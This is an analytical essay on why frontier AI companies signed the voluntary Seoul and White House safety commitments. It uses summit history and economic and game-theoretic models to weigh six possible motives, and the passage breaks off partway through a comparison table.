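# Why frontier AI developers signed voluntary safety pledges at international summits

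## What the companies signed, and six explanations for it

Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made safety promises at or around international AI summits. No law enforces these promises. The most detailed are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at the time and four more joined later. They promised to publish rules for handling dangerous models and, in the extreme case, not to build or release such a model. A company could have at least six reasons to promise this, and they give different grounds for expecting it to keep its word.

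### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The sequence began in September 2023, when Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta answered on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's index of the answers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also lists one from Inflection.

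The request covered nine areas, including the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the labelling of AI-generated material and the monitoring of misuse. The area that mattered most later was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which risks it will watch for, whom it will notify when it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind dates from that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Such a policy, now usually called a safety framework, sets out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when it finds them.

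Companies had no common text to sign at Bletchley. They described their own practices, some of which were already under way. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), for example, is an update on earlier promises. On the second day, executives from ten companies and company divisions joined government leaders for a session on testing. The chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ends with a "shared ambition" to work together. According to a slightly more definite statement to the UK Parliament, the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models.

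Six months later, in Seoul, companies signed a single text in which they agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. On the second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals on shared thresholds for severe risk, also in time for France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The plan made sense if the summits were to remain a venue where leading companies would present and improve their frameworks, which RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* regards as one of their original roles.

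France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and at the meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 the emphasis moved from safety to the adoption of AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* calls this a "significant narrative shift". The deadline for the frameworks therefore fell at a summit whose host no longer treated them as central. MLex, a regulatory news service, described the companies' responses around that date as patchy, and by December 2025 METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories.

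At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which concern data on how people use AI and the testing of models in under-represented languages. The governments' declarations also referred less to AI safety over time, with 15 references in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *For People, Planet, and Progress*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors but that the official outcome included neither (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

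### The Seoul text

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four companies, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia and Magic, from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI, from China. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer at the time, is not on the list, though it had joined sixteen other Chinese firms in a similar domestic pledge in December 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

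The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is short. It has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions. The only deadline is in the preamble, which commits each company to publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. This is the easiest part for outsiders to check, because they only need to see whether each company published a framework on time.

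Five of the eight paragraphs cover the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Each company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models, always before release and "as appropriate" before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable. According to METR, one threshold G42 later chose was a model that could help a person with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon. The company then explains which safeguards will keep risks below its thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause pledge is the most demanding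 sentence in the document. The fifth paragraph is a general promise to keep investing in all of these measures.

The second outcome, accountability, has a single paragraph, which covers only internal measures. The company will adhere to the first five paragraphs, keep its own governance arrangements under review, and assign roles and resources to the work. Under the third outcome, transparency towards outsiders, companies will publish how they are implementing the commitments. They will also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks and adherence, so a company could satisfy this duty by explaining that these groups take no part.

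The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. It qualifies risk assessment before and during training, the use of results from internal and external evaluations, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments. These are mostly places where someone other than the company might have had a say. The pledge uses "will" for setting thresholds, but "should" for explaining them and giving examples of intolerable risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes another exception, which lets a company withhold information from the public if the company judges that publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

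Two features of the drafting matter more than the qualifiers. First, the text defines frontier AI as only those models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that almost nothing in the text applies to it yet. Second, the preamble allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided that the companies explain the change in public. The pause pledge is in paragraph IV, so, read literally, the signatories reserved the right to revise even that. A company that rewrites its framework and publicly explains why has arguably kept to the text.

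No one monitors the Seoul Commitments or can impose a penalty under them. The text names no body to receive the frameworks, judge their quality or decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has no procedure for complaints and no consequence for missing the deadline. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning researcher who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the pledge at the time but added that regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. When Computer Weekly asked the British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

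Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had also signed an earlier pledge, which researchers have studied more closely. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) include red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model to find its faults), protecting model weights, public reporting and research on societal risks. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Seoul preamble repeats all eight, in nearly the same words, as "current best practices". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*,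 divided the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies. They point out that this pledge, too, had no monitoring mechanism.

### Six explanations

*Pre-emption* means signing a voluntary pledge to make a binding rule less likely, later or weaker. The pledge is aimed at lawmakers and regulators, who may conclude that the industry is already handling the problem. This explanation assumes that the company sees some real chance that a costly binding rule will pass if it does nothing.

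*Reputational signalling* means that a company signs to persuade a wider audience of customers, journalists and the general public that it is careful. Donelan made the commercial link in October 2023, when she argued that openness increases public trust and that trust drives uptake. But outsiders learn little from a signature, because a careless company could also sign for free. They would learn more from a costly signal, an act that a careless company would find too expensive to copy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through, in a press release that the *Journal of Cyber Policy* (2025) reprinted.

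The *low compliance cost* explanation involves no particular audience. A company signs because the pledge adds little to what it already does, or little that anyone could hold it to. OpenAI, for example, had adopted its safety framework the year before the Seoul summit. This alone explains only why a company had little reason to refuse. Explaining why it signed also requires some benefit, even a small one such as the goodwill of two host governments.

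A company may instead care more about its rivals' signatures than its own. If it already spends money and time on safety, or would like to, it may fear losing ground to competitors that do not. A shared pledge could establish an *industry baseline*, a minimum standard that everyone expects all competitors to keep, so that none loses ground by keeping it.

One explanation is *pressure from staff and investors*. Researchers who are uneasy about what they are building can leave, possibly for a competitor, and investors may worry about a scandal or a lawsuit. Managers can point to a signed pledge to try to reassure both groups.

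*Sincere concern about safety* is the simplest of the six explanations. On this account, a company's leaders believe that their models could do severe harm and that the pledge will help prevent it. But a worried company could also be careful in private, so this explanation needs a reason for making the promise public. Perhaps the leaders want to bind their successors, or themselves if they later come under commercial pressure. Perhaps they want rivals to join, in which case sincere concern is hard to distinguish from the wish for an industry baseline.

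### Why the signature does not reveal the motive

All six explanations predict that a company would sign, and the wording doesn't help to distinguish them because careful and cynical companies signed the same text. Statements made on the day deserve some attention, but a company that signed to delay a law would be unlikely to say so in a government press release.

This problem is worse because the pledge demands little of its signatories. Suppose that a company signs whenever it expects the combined benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. If the pledge were demanding, only companies with a strong motive would sign, and the list of signatories would show which companies had one. The Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds and attaches no penalty to missing them, so the expected drawbacks are small and a weak version of almost any motive is enough. The British and South Korean governments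 also invited companies to sign, so a company they invited was deciding whether to turn down two governments in public, which is different from deciding whether to volunteer.

One company can have several motives at once. The staff who deal with legislators may recommend signing because they think it could slow down a bill, while safety researchers recommend it because they think it could get their tests taken seriously. The mix of motives probably also varies between signatories. Nvidia mainly sells chips and Samsung mainly sells devices, so neither has the same stake in rules on frontier models as OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese and Emirati signatories face different legislatures from American ones, if they face any legislative threat at all.

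Some of the motives reinforce each other. A pledge meant to hold off regulation works better if the public believes in it, so a company trying to pre-empt regulation also has a reason to care about its reputation. Other motives conflict, though the conflict may stay hidden for years. When the second group of companies joined the American pledge, the White House called it "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A company that sincerely wanted a law could sign that text, and so could one that hoped to avoid a law. They would probably act differently only once a legislature took up a bill on the same subject.

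## What theory predicts if each explanation is true

A company that follows its own interests keeps a pledge for as long as it gains more from it than it loses. Five of the six explanations concern the gains: a lower chance of legislation, a better reputation, restraint by rivals, calmer staff and investors, or a lower chance of disaster. The sixth, the low-cost explanation, concerns the losses. The gains presumably outweighed the losses for every company when it signed, so signing alone doesn't show which explanation is true. The explanations predict different behaviour later, because each gain depends on something different. If legislators lose interest in AI, a company that signed to hold them off gains little from keeping the pledge, while a company that signed to keep its researchers still has the same reason to honour it.

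Much of the relevant theory comes from the economics of pollution, where voluntary agreements between companies and governments have been common since the 1990s. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) describes firms that use such agreements to reduce their regulatory burden, develop new skills before their competitors do, and show customers that they behave responsibly.

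### Signing to make a law less likely

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who want stricter rules but have to pay to enter politics. Firms can keep them out by offering some restraint in advance. Suppose a strict rule would be worth 50 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 30, so they would campaign. If firms voluntarily make improvements worth 25, a campaign could win only another 25, which is less than it costs. Consumers then stay out, and firms make only half the improvements the law would have required. If a scandal cut the cost of campaigning to 10, firms would have to offer more than 40 to prevent a campaign.

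In economists' usual models of entry, an established firm keeps a newcomer out by worsening the newcomer's prospects. Here the firms deter entry by making consumers better off, so pre-emption can produce real improvements. Evidence that an AI company did something useful after signing therefore doesn't rule out pre-emption.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator and a single polluter who can always find an agreement that both prefer to waiting for the legislature to act, since a voluntary approach can be more flexible and cheaper to administer. How much the polluter agrees to clean up depends on how likely a law is. If a law is likely enough, the agreement can, but need not, reach the level of clean-up that would be best for society.

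The same reasoning works for an AI company. Suppose a binding rule would cost the company 100, and lawmakers will pass it with probability 0.4 if the company does nothing. Its expected cost is 40. A pledge costs 10 to keep and cuts the probability to 0.2, which lowers the total expected cost to 30, so the company signs. Then an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation, and the probability drops to 0.05 without the pledge and 0.025 with it. Keeping the pledge now has an expected cost of 12.5, compared with 5 for dropping it. The company would be better off without the pledge, even though its models are as dangerous as before and its safeguards cost the same.

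A pledge is worth keeping while it costs less than the cost of the rule multiplied by the reduction in the rule's probability. The pledge in this example always halves that probability, so the company breaks even when the threat is 0.2. The most it would pay for a pledge is 20 when the threat is 0.4 and 2.5 when the threat is 0.05. If the threat falls to 0.05, the company could weaken the pledge until it costs less than 2.5 instead of withdrawing, provided lawmakers would still find the weaker pledge persuasive. Weakening seems more likely because open withdrawal attracts attention.

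This prediction applies only when the threat falls for an outside reason, such as an election or a court ruling. If the pledge itself lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, a company that dropped it would face 0.4 again. Even when the threat is low, a company might also keep a pledge that requires little, in case the next government revives the threat.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests a rival account of why such pledges exist. It considers schemes in which a government offers firms good publicity and a little technical help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these schemes as a low-cost way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. Lyon's more general model also allows for the possibility that governments use them as weak tools when political opposition has made a tax infeasible. Pledges would then appear where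 the threat of regulation is already low, because officials want to show some result. The host governments of the Seoul summit did offer publicity. If they were in the position Lyon describes, the companies had little regulation to pre-empt and must have signed for other reasons.

So far we have considered a single company facing its lawmakers, as does much of the early theory, including Segerson and Miceli's (1998) journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. But a law normally covers a whole industry, which creates a free-rider problem, because a firm that does nothing also benefits when other firms' efforts hold off the law. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms. Each earns 100 when it emits ten units of pollution. Cutting emissions lowers its earnings by the square of the cut, so cutting two units costs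 it 4 and cutting four units costs it 16. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of 4 per unit if the firms miss this target. Under the tax, each firm would cut two units and earn 64 after tax.

If both firms volunteer, each cuts two units and keeps 96. If only one volunteers, it must cut four units and keeps 84, while the other pollutes as before and keeps the full 100. The second firm therefore prefers to stay out. The first still prefers to volunteer alone, because it would keep only 64 if neither firm volunteered. In the stable outcome, exactly one firm makes all the cuts and the tax is never imposed. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern in a model with many firms, in which the industry meets its target although generally only some firms take part. Because the firms are identical, the model cannot predict which ones will. A company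 that refused to sign may therefore have wanted to avoid the law just as much as one that signed.

A more demanding target makes cooperation more fragile. If the regulator in the example wants total emissions of 12 units, a lone volunteer ends up with 36, the same as under the tax, so nobody volunteering also becomes a stable outcome.

The Seoul Commitments have no collective target, so a missing signature doesn't force anyone else to do more. A company can still free-ride, because its own signature only slightly lowers the chance of the rule. If twenty signatures together cut that chance from 0.4 to 0.2, and each contributes equally, then each lowers it by one percentage point. A company that would lose 100 under the rule can therefore expect to gain 1 by signing, while the pledge costs it 10. It wouldn't sign for this reason alone, but it might if the pledge cost less than 1 or if its absence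 would be conspicuous. Lawmakers could take a market leader's absence as proof that the voluntary approach had failed, but they would hardly notice a small company's. The pre-emption explanation therefore predicts signatures from prominent companies that the threatened law would hurt, and gives smaller companies less reason to sign unless the pledge is nearly free.

The same calculation applies when a prominent signatory breaks its pledge. If lawmakers then give up on voluntary measures, the probability returns to 0.4 whatever the other signatories do. Each of them would expect to pay 50 if it kept the pledge and 40 if it dropped it. If lawmakers instead judge each company separately, the others have no reason to drop the pledge too.

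### Why a free signature reveals nothing

Customers and journalists cannot see how careful a company is, much as an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be. Signalling theory began with the employer's problem, in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In a version of the model set out in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, employers observe education but not productivity, and each year of education takes less money and effort for one group of people than for another. If that group is also more productive, employers can infer something about a person's productivity from a long education.

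Education shows employers which workers are productive only if it is neither too short nor too long. Suppose employers pay a premium of 20 to anyone they believe is productive, and each year of education costs a productive worker 4 and an unproductive one 8. Two years would cost them 8 and 16, so both would study to earn the premium and employers would learn nothing. Three years would cost 12 and 24, so only productive workers would gain. Six years would cost both more than the premium, so neither would gain. Education separates the two groups when it costs productive workers less than the premium and unproductive workers more. Here, that means between two and a half and five years.

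An AI company's pledge is a reliable signal only if signing costs a careful company less than the benefit of looking careful, and costs a careless company more than that benefit. Suppose the benefit is 20, and a company that signs must let outside inspectors examine each model before release. A careful company has already done most of the tests, so inspection costs it 10. A careless company would have to delay its releases and fix the problems inspectors found, which would cost it 30. Only the careful company signs, so the public can take a signature as evidence that a company is careful.

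Without inspectors, signing costs the careful company and the careless one the same amount, 1, for writing a document and sending an executive to a summit. The careful company would have run its tests anyway, and the careless one doesn't intend to run any. Both sign, because the public would assume that a company that refused was careless and give it nothing. If half of all companies are careful and the public knows this, it gives every signatory half the benefit, or 10. That is what it would have given them if nobody had signed, because the public can't tell from a signature whether a company is careful. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. Reputational signalling therefore predicts a long list of signatories for an unverified pledge, even if many of them are careless.

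*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is hard to fake, but the pledge to assess risks during training is easy.

A promise can still carry a cost if breaking it would hurt. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, define costly signals broadly, as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. They apply four kinds to AI:

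- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate models.
- *Sunk costs* arise at the start and cannot be recovered, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, for example through continuing verification of AI systems.
- *Reducible costs* also arise at the start, but the sender can offset them over time by its later actions. Their examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

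The list comes from research on how states signal to each other. Quek (2020) derived it in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* from two questions: whether the sender pays now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. For example, a deposit would be a reducible cost if a company paid it now and got it back once an auditor confirmed that the company had kept its promise.

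Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also apply the scheme to companies. Anthropic held back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product, and they call this an installment cost because Anthropic could not recover what the delay cost it. A careless company would have found the same delay harder to accept. They warn that companies may think about such costs differently from how governments do.

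The Seoul Commitments mostly work by tying hands, because the pause pledge costs a company nothing until it wants to break it. Publishing a framework also involves a small sunk cost, and a company that keeps a permanent testing team bears an instalment cost. Quek tested these three mechanisms and a fourth, reducible costs, in controlled experiments. High costs made signals more credible under all four mechanisms, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. The experiments concern signals between states, so they apply only loosely to AI companies, but they suggest that a sceptical audience would give a Seoul signature little credit.

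How strongly a promise binds a company depends on the penalty for breaking it and the chance of getting caught. If exposure would cost a company 30 and outsiders detect one breach in five, the expected penalty is 6, so the company will keep a promise that costs it 5 and break one that costs it 15. If outsiders could detect four breaches in five, the expected penalty would rise to 24. If looking careful is worth 20, a company that planned to cheat would then be better off not signing, and signing would distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Vague wording weakens that signal, because a company that is caught can argue about what it promised. The distinctive prediction of reputational signalling is therefore that companies will keep the parts that outsiders can check, such as publishing a framework by a deadline, and neglect the rest.

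Even an honest signal may lose its value over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two obstacles. The first, a "power shift", is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the sender could gain later. An aggressive state could act restrained until it is strong enough, then break its word. The second, a "type shift", is that the sender's intentions change, because new people take over or because power changes the people already there. Companies face milder versions of both. A company that would lose 6 by breaking its promise may resist a gain of 5 today but give in when a new model is worth 50, and a new chief executive may care less about keeping a predecessor's promise.

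*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist that sells goods of low environmental quality if it deals with its customers only once, but can have reason to build a reputation if it deals with them repeatedly. Similarly, an AI company that hopes to sell to the same banks and hospitals for many years has more to lose from breaking a safety promise than one that needs a single successful launch.

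If a company signed to protect its reputation, a weaker threat of regulation should make little difference to it, because its customers are still watching. It has more reason to stay when a rival abandons the pledge. Suppose five of ten signatories are careful, and three of the careless ones openly quit. Careful companies then make up five of the remaining seven, so the public values a signature about 40% more.

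### When the pledge costs almost nothing

Keeping a pledge may cost a company little money because the pledge demands little or because the company already does what it demands. It may even save money. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions the argument that pollution is a symptom of wasteful production, so cutting it also cuts costs. The equivalent for AI would be that tests for dangerous capabilities also find faults that would have annoyed customers.

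If companies signed only because signing required little of them, it should not change what they do. Each company would keep running whatever tests it already ran and add none. This prediction is hard to check from published safety frameworks alone, because a company may publish practices it had followed for years. Comparing its conduct before and after signing would be better evidence.

If the pledge costs 1 and earns the company goodwill worth 2, a weaker threat of regulation changes neither figure. A rival's defection matters only if the rival's new speed makes delay more expensive. A rise in the cost of safeguards matters immediately, because this company can absorb an increase of only 1, whereas the company that signed to pre-empt a law was gaining 20 at a cost of 10 and could absorb up to 10. The company that signed for goodwill should therefore be among the first to weaken its pledge.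 It will rewrite the text only if the text is precise enough to constrain it. A company whose framework promises "appropriate" testing can do less testing without changing a word, so an unchanged document is weak evidence of adherence.

### When keeping the pledge depends on rivals

A company that wants an industry baseline is willing to be careful as long as its competitors are. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. Suppose there are two companies, and one of them receives the following payoffs, with the other in the same position:

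| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the pledge** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company does not** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best when both keep the pledge. But a company that keeps it alone bears the cost and loses the market, so its decision depends on how much it trusts the other. If the rival keeps the pledge with probability *q*, keeping it brings the company 4*q* on average, and breaking it brings 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Keeping the pledge is better only if *q* is more than two-thirds.

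This condition is hard to meet when there are many rivals. If a single defector is enough to spoil the baseline and rivals decide independently, a company with five rivals must think each of them about 92 per cent likely to keep the pledge before the chance that all do so reaches two-thirds. Each Seoul signatory has nineteen rivals if it counts all the others, which raises the figure to about 98 per cent. A company probably worries only about its two or three closest rivals, though. The baseline explanation therefore predicts that a company will care a great deal about who else signs.

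A public signing ceremony raises this trust less than one might expect, because a company has a reason to sign whether or not it plans to keep the pledge. A company that has already decided to ignore the pledge still gets 3 if its rival keeps it and 2 if the rival doesn't, so it also wants the rival to be careful. The rival should know this, so companies need some way to check on each other. Brundage makes a similar point in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, writing that competitors want to know others are taking precautions so that they can avoid cutting corners to keep up.

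The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if it is more profitable to exploit a careful rival than to be careful too, perhaps because the first company to release a new kind of model will take most of the market. If the 3 in the table becomes 5, breaking the pledge brings 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from keeping it for any possible *q*. Trust doesn't help, because each company does better by breaking the pledge whatever the other does. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

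A penalty can turn this into an assurance game. If signatories are fined 1.5 for breaking the pledge, a company that breaks it receives 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one. Keeping the pledge is then worthwhile if the rival is at least 50% likely to keep it. With a fine above 2, keeping it is worthwhile whatever the rival does. The Seoul Commitments have no fine, so they could sustain a baseline only among companies that were already in an assurance game.

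Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied this problem in a longer race. Two developers compete over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost of 1 and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and, in the main examples, advances at speed 1.5. They share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, far more than the income along the way, and they split it if they tie. The unsafe developer risks a disaster in which it would lose everything it has gained.

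Whether developers benefit from caution depends on this risk and on how much faster an unsafe developer is. If an unsafe developer is *s* times as fast as a safe one, two unsafe developers together do better than two safe ones when the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*. But developers who copy whatever is working best for others will be unsafe up to a higher limit, 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer can also beat a safe one to the prize. When *s* is 1.5, these limits are about 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the two developers do better combined if both are unsafe. Between the limits, they would do better if both were safe, but competition makes them unsafe. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without any encouragement. According to earlier work that Han and colleagues cite, this last range disappears as the number of competitors grows.

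A regulator could punish every unsafe act. This works in the middle zone if the punishment is effective, but in the low-risk zone it suppresses beneficial risk-taking, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. The regulator could avoid this if it knew the true risk, but it usually doesn't when a technology is new.

In the model, developers decide whether to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both developers agree, and one that breaks it can be punished by being slowed down. Some developers commit and keep their word, some commit and cheat, and others refuse to commit and take risks openly, without punishment. Another type never commits but is always safe. Enforcers are safe towards a partner that has committed, punish it if it cheats, and take risks with anyone who refuses to commit. The simulation has 100 players, and successful strategies spread by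 imitation.

At low risk, the open risk-takers come to dominate. The enforcers dominate in the lower part of the middle zone, and developers who are safe without any commitment dominate at higher levels of risk. Each outcome is roughly the best one for the population as a whole, and the regulator does not need to know which risk zone it is in. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. However, some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat.

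The word "voluntary" in the paper's title could mislead readers thinking of the Seoul Commitments. Developers in the model can refuse to make a commitment, but they face sanctions if they break one, and Han and colleagues call those sanctions essential to the result. Under these rules an honest risk-taker doesn't sign, so a refusal is informative. Without sanctions, a developer that plans to cheat loses nothing by signing. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, since a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that caused it. Counting everyone else's losses would shrink the zone in which risk-taking is "collectively" better.

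The enforcers are careful with those who have committed but take risks against everyone else, as a company would if it wanted only a baseline. In a real pledge, this would appear as a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its own safeguards according to what its rivals do. The baseline explanation predicts that companies will want such clauses and use them when a rival defects. It also predicts precise wording, since a vague standard gives no assurance about how others will behave. Under this explanation, companies can tolerate expensive safeguards if every competitor has to pay for them.

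A company might also want a baseline in order to disadvantage its competitors. Innes and Sam (2008) list the hope of bringing about tighter standards that raise rivals' costs as one motive for voluntary pollution cuts. A company with a large safety team might support a demanding baseline because smaller competitors would struggle to meet it. It would want precise rules that apply to everyone, as would a company seeking protection from careless rivals, so the wording cannot show which motive a company had.

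### Pressure from inside, and sincere concern

Staff can influence whether a company signs because they can resign. Suppose a company expects five researchers to resign if it refuses, and replacing each would cost 4 units. Refusing would then cost 20, so the company gains by signing a pledge that costs 10. Researchers who object to a company's conduct have the most influence when a more careful employer would hire them. If the rival that might have hired them drops its own pledge, perhaps only one of the five would still resign. Replacing that researcher would cost 4, which is less than the cost of keeping the pledge, so the company would gain by dropping it. Staff pressure also weakens if the most worried researchers have already left.

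Staff are harder to impress with vague language than the public is, because they can see whether the tests take place. A pledge meant for them should therefore come with internal arrangements, such as assigned responsibilities, a budget and a safe way to complain. In the Seoul text, developers promise to assign roles and resources, which fits this explanation, but governments would probably have asked for that anyway.

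Investors are a less dependable source of pressure. While safeguards are cheap, investors may see a pledge as insurance. Innes and Sam's list of motives includes two that investors would recognise, avoiding future liability and deterring boycotts. If safeguards become expensive, or a rival gains ground by dropping its own, the same investors may want the company to relax its safeguards, which would put them at odds with staff. Resignations or open letters after the company weakened its pledge would show that some employees cared about it, but not that the company had signed it for their sake.

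If a company's leaders are sincerely concerned, they count a disaster as a loss in itself, beyond any fines or lost sales. Suppose they put that loss at 2,000 and believe that the safeguards they have promised reduce the probability of disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safeguards are then worth 40 to them. They would keep a pledge that costs 10 whether or not a law is likely, and would still keep it at 30, by which point the company in the pre-emption example has given up. At 60 they would give up too. A sincere company would weaken its pledge later than others, but it might still do so under heavy pressure, so weakening it then is poor evidence that the concern was never real. How late this happens depends on numbers that outsiders cannot observe.

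If the leaders fear that they or their successors will give in to commercial pressure, they have a reason to make the promise hard to escape, so they would want precise thresholds and an outside body with the power to enforce them. The Seoul text has neither, but sixteen companies had to accept it, and a joint text can be only about as strict as its least willing signatory allows. Each company's own safety framework is better evidence of whether its leaders wanted to bind themselves, because the company chose the wording.

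How a sincere company responds to a rival's defection depends on whether its leaders expect both companies' models to be in use or one to dominate the market. Suppose its new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its careless rival's has a 3 per cent chance. If both models would be in use, the total risk is about 4 per cent, and the careful company can reduce it to 3 per cent by holding its model back, so it should keep its pause pledge. If only one model will dominate, the careful company triples the danger by pausing and leaving the market to its rival. Its leaders could then sincerely conclude that they should relax their safeguards and compete.

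A company that only wants to make money can use the same argument. Unlike that company, a sincere one that feels forced to compete should still welcome a law that also binds its rivals, and should keep whatever safeguards it can while staying competitive.

### Which observations can separate the explanations

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If a company has an 80 per cent chance of weakening its pledge after the regulatory threat falls under the pre-emption explanation, and a 20 per cent chance under the low-cost explanation, then a weakening multiplies the odds in favour of pre-emption by four. If the chance is 70 per cent under both, a weakening does not change the odds, however striking it is.

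The most useful single event for telling the explanations apart is a fall in the threat of regulation, because only pre-emption directly predicts that companies will respond by weakening their pledges. But if a company that signed to pre-empt a law weakens its pledge, a rival that signed to get a common baseline may follow, even if it never cared about the law. The order in which companies weaken their pledges therefore matters, because the first company's move is better evidence of its motive than the last company's.

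If a government turns against regulation in the same year that safeguards become expensive and competition intensifies, almost every explanation predicts that developers will weaken their pledges to some degree. The text of a revised pledge will not show which change caused the weakening.

The table shows what each of the six explanations predicts for five observations. Explanations with the same letter in a column make the same basic prediction, so that observation cannot distinguish between them, except sometimes by its timing.

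| Explanation | Who signs | How vague the text is | Regulatory threat falls | Safeguards become expensive | A rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-emption** | Prominent companies that a law would hurt | As vague as lawmakers will accept (B) | Weakening | Weakening once the cost exceeds the value of a less likely law (E) | Weakening if the pledge can no longer hold off a law (G), otherwise no change (F) |
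| **Reputational signalling** | Nearly every company invited, if nobody verifies the pledge (A) | As vague as customers will accept (B) | No change (D) | Neglect of the parts that outsiders cannot check | No change, with more publicity for keeping the pledge (F) |
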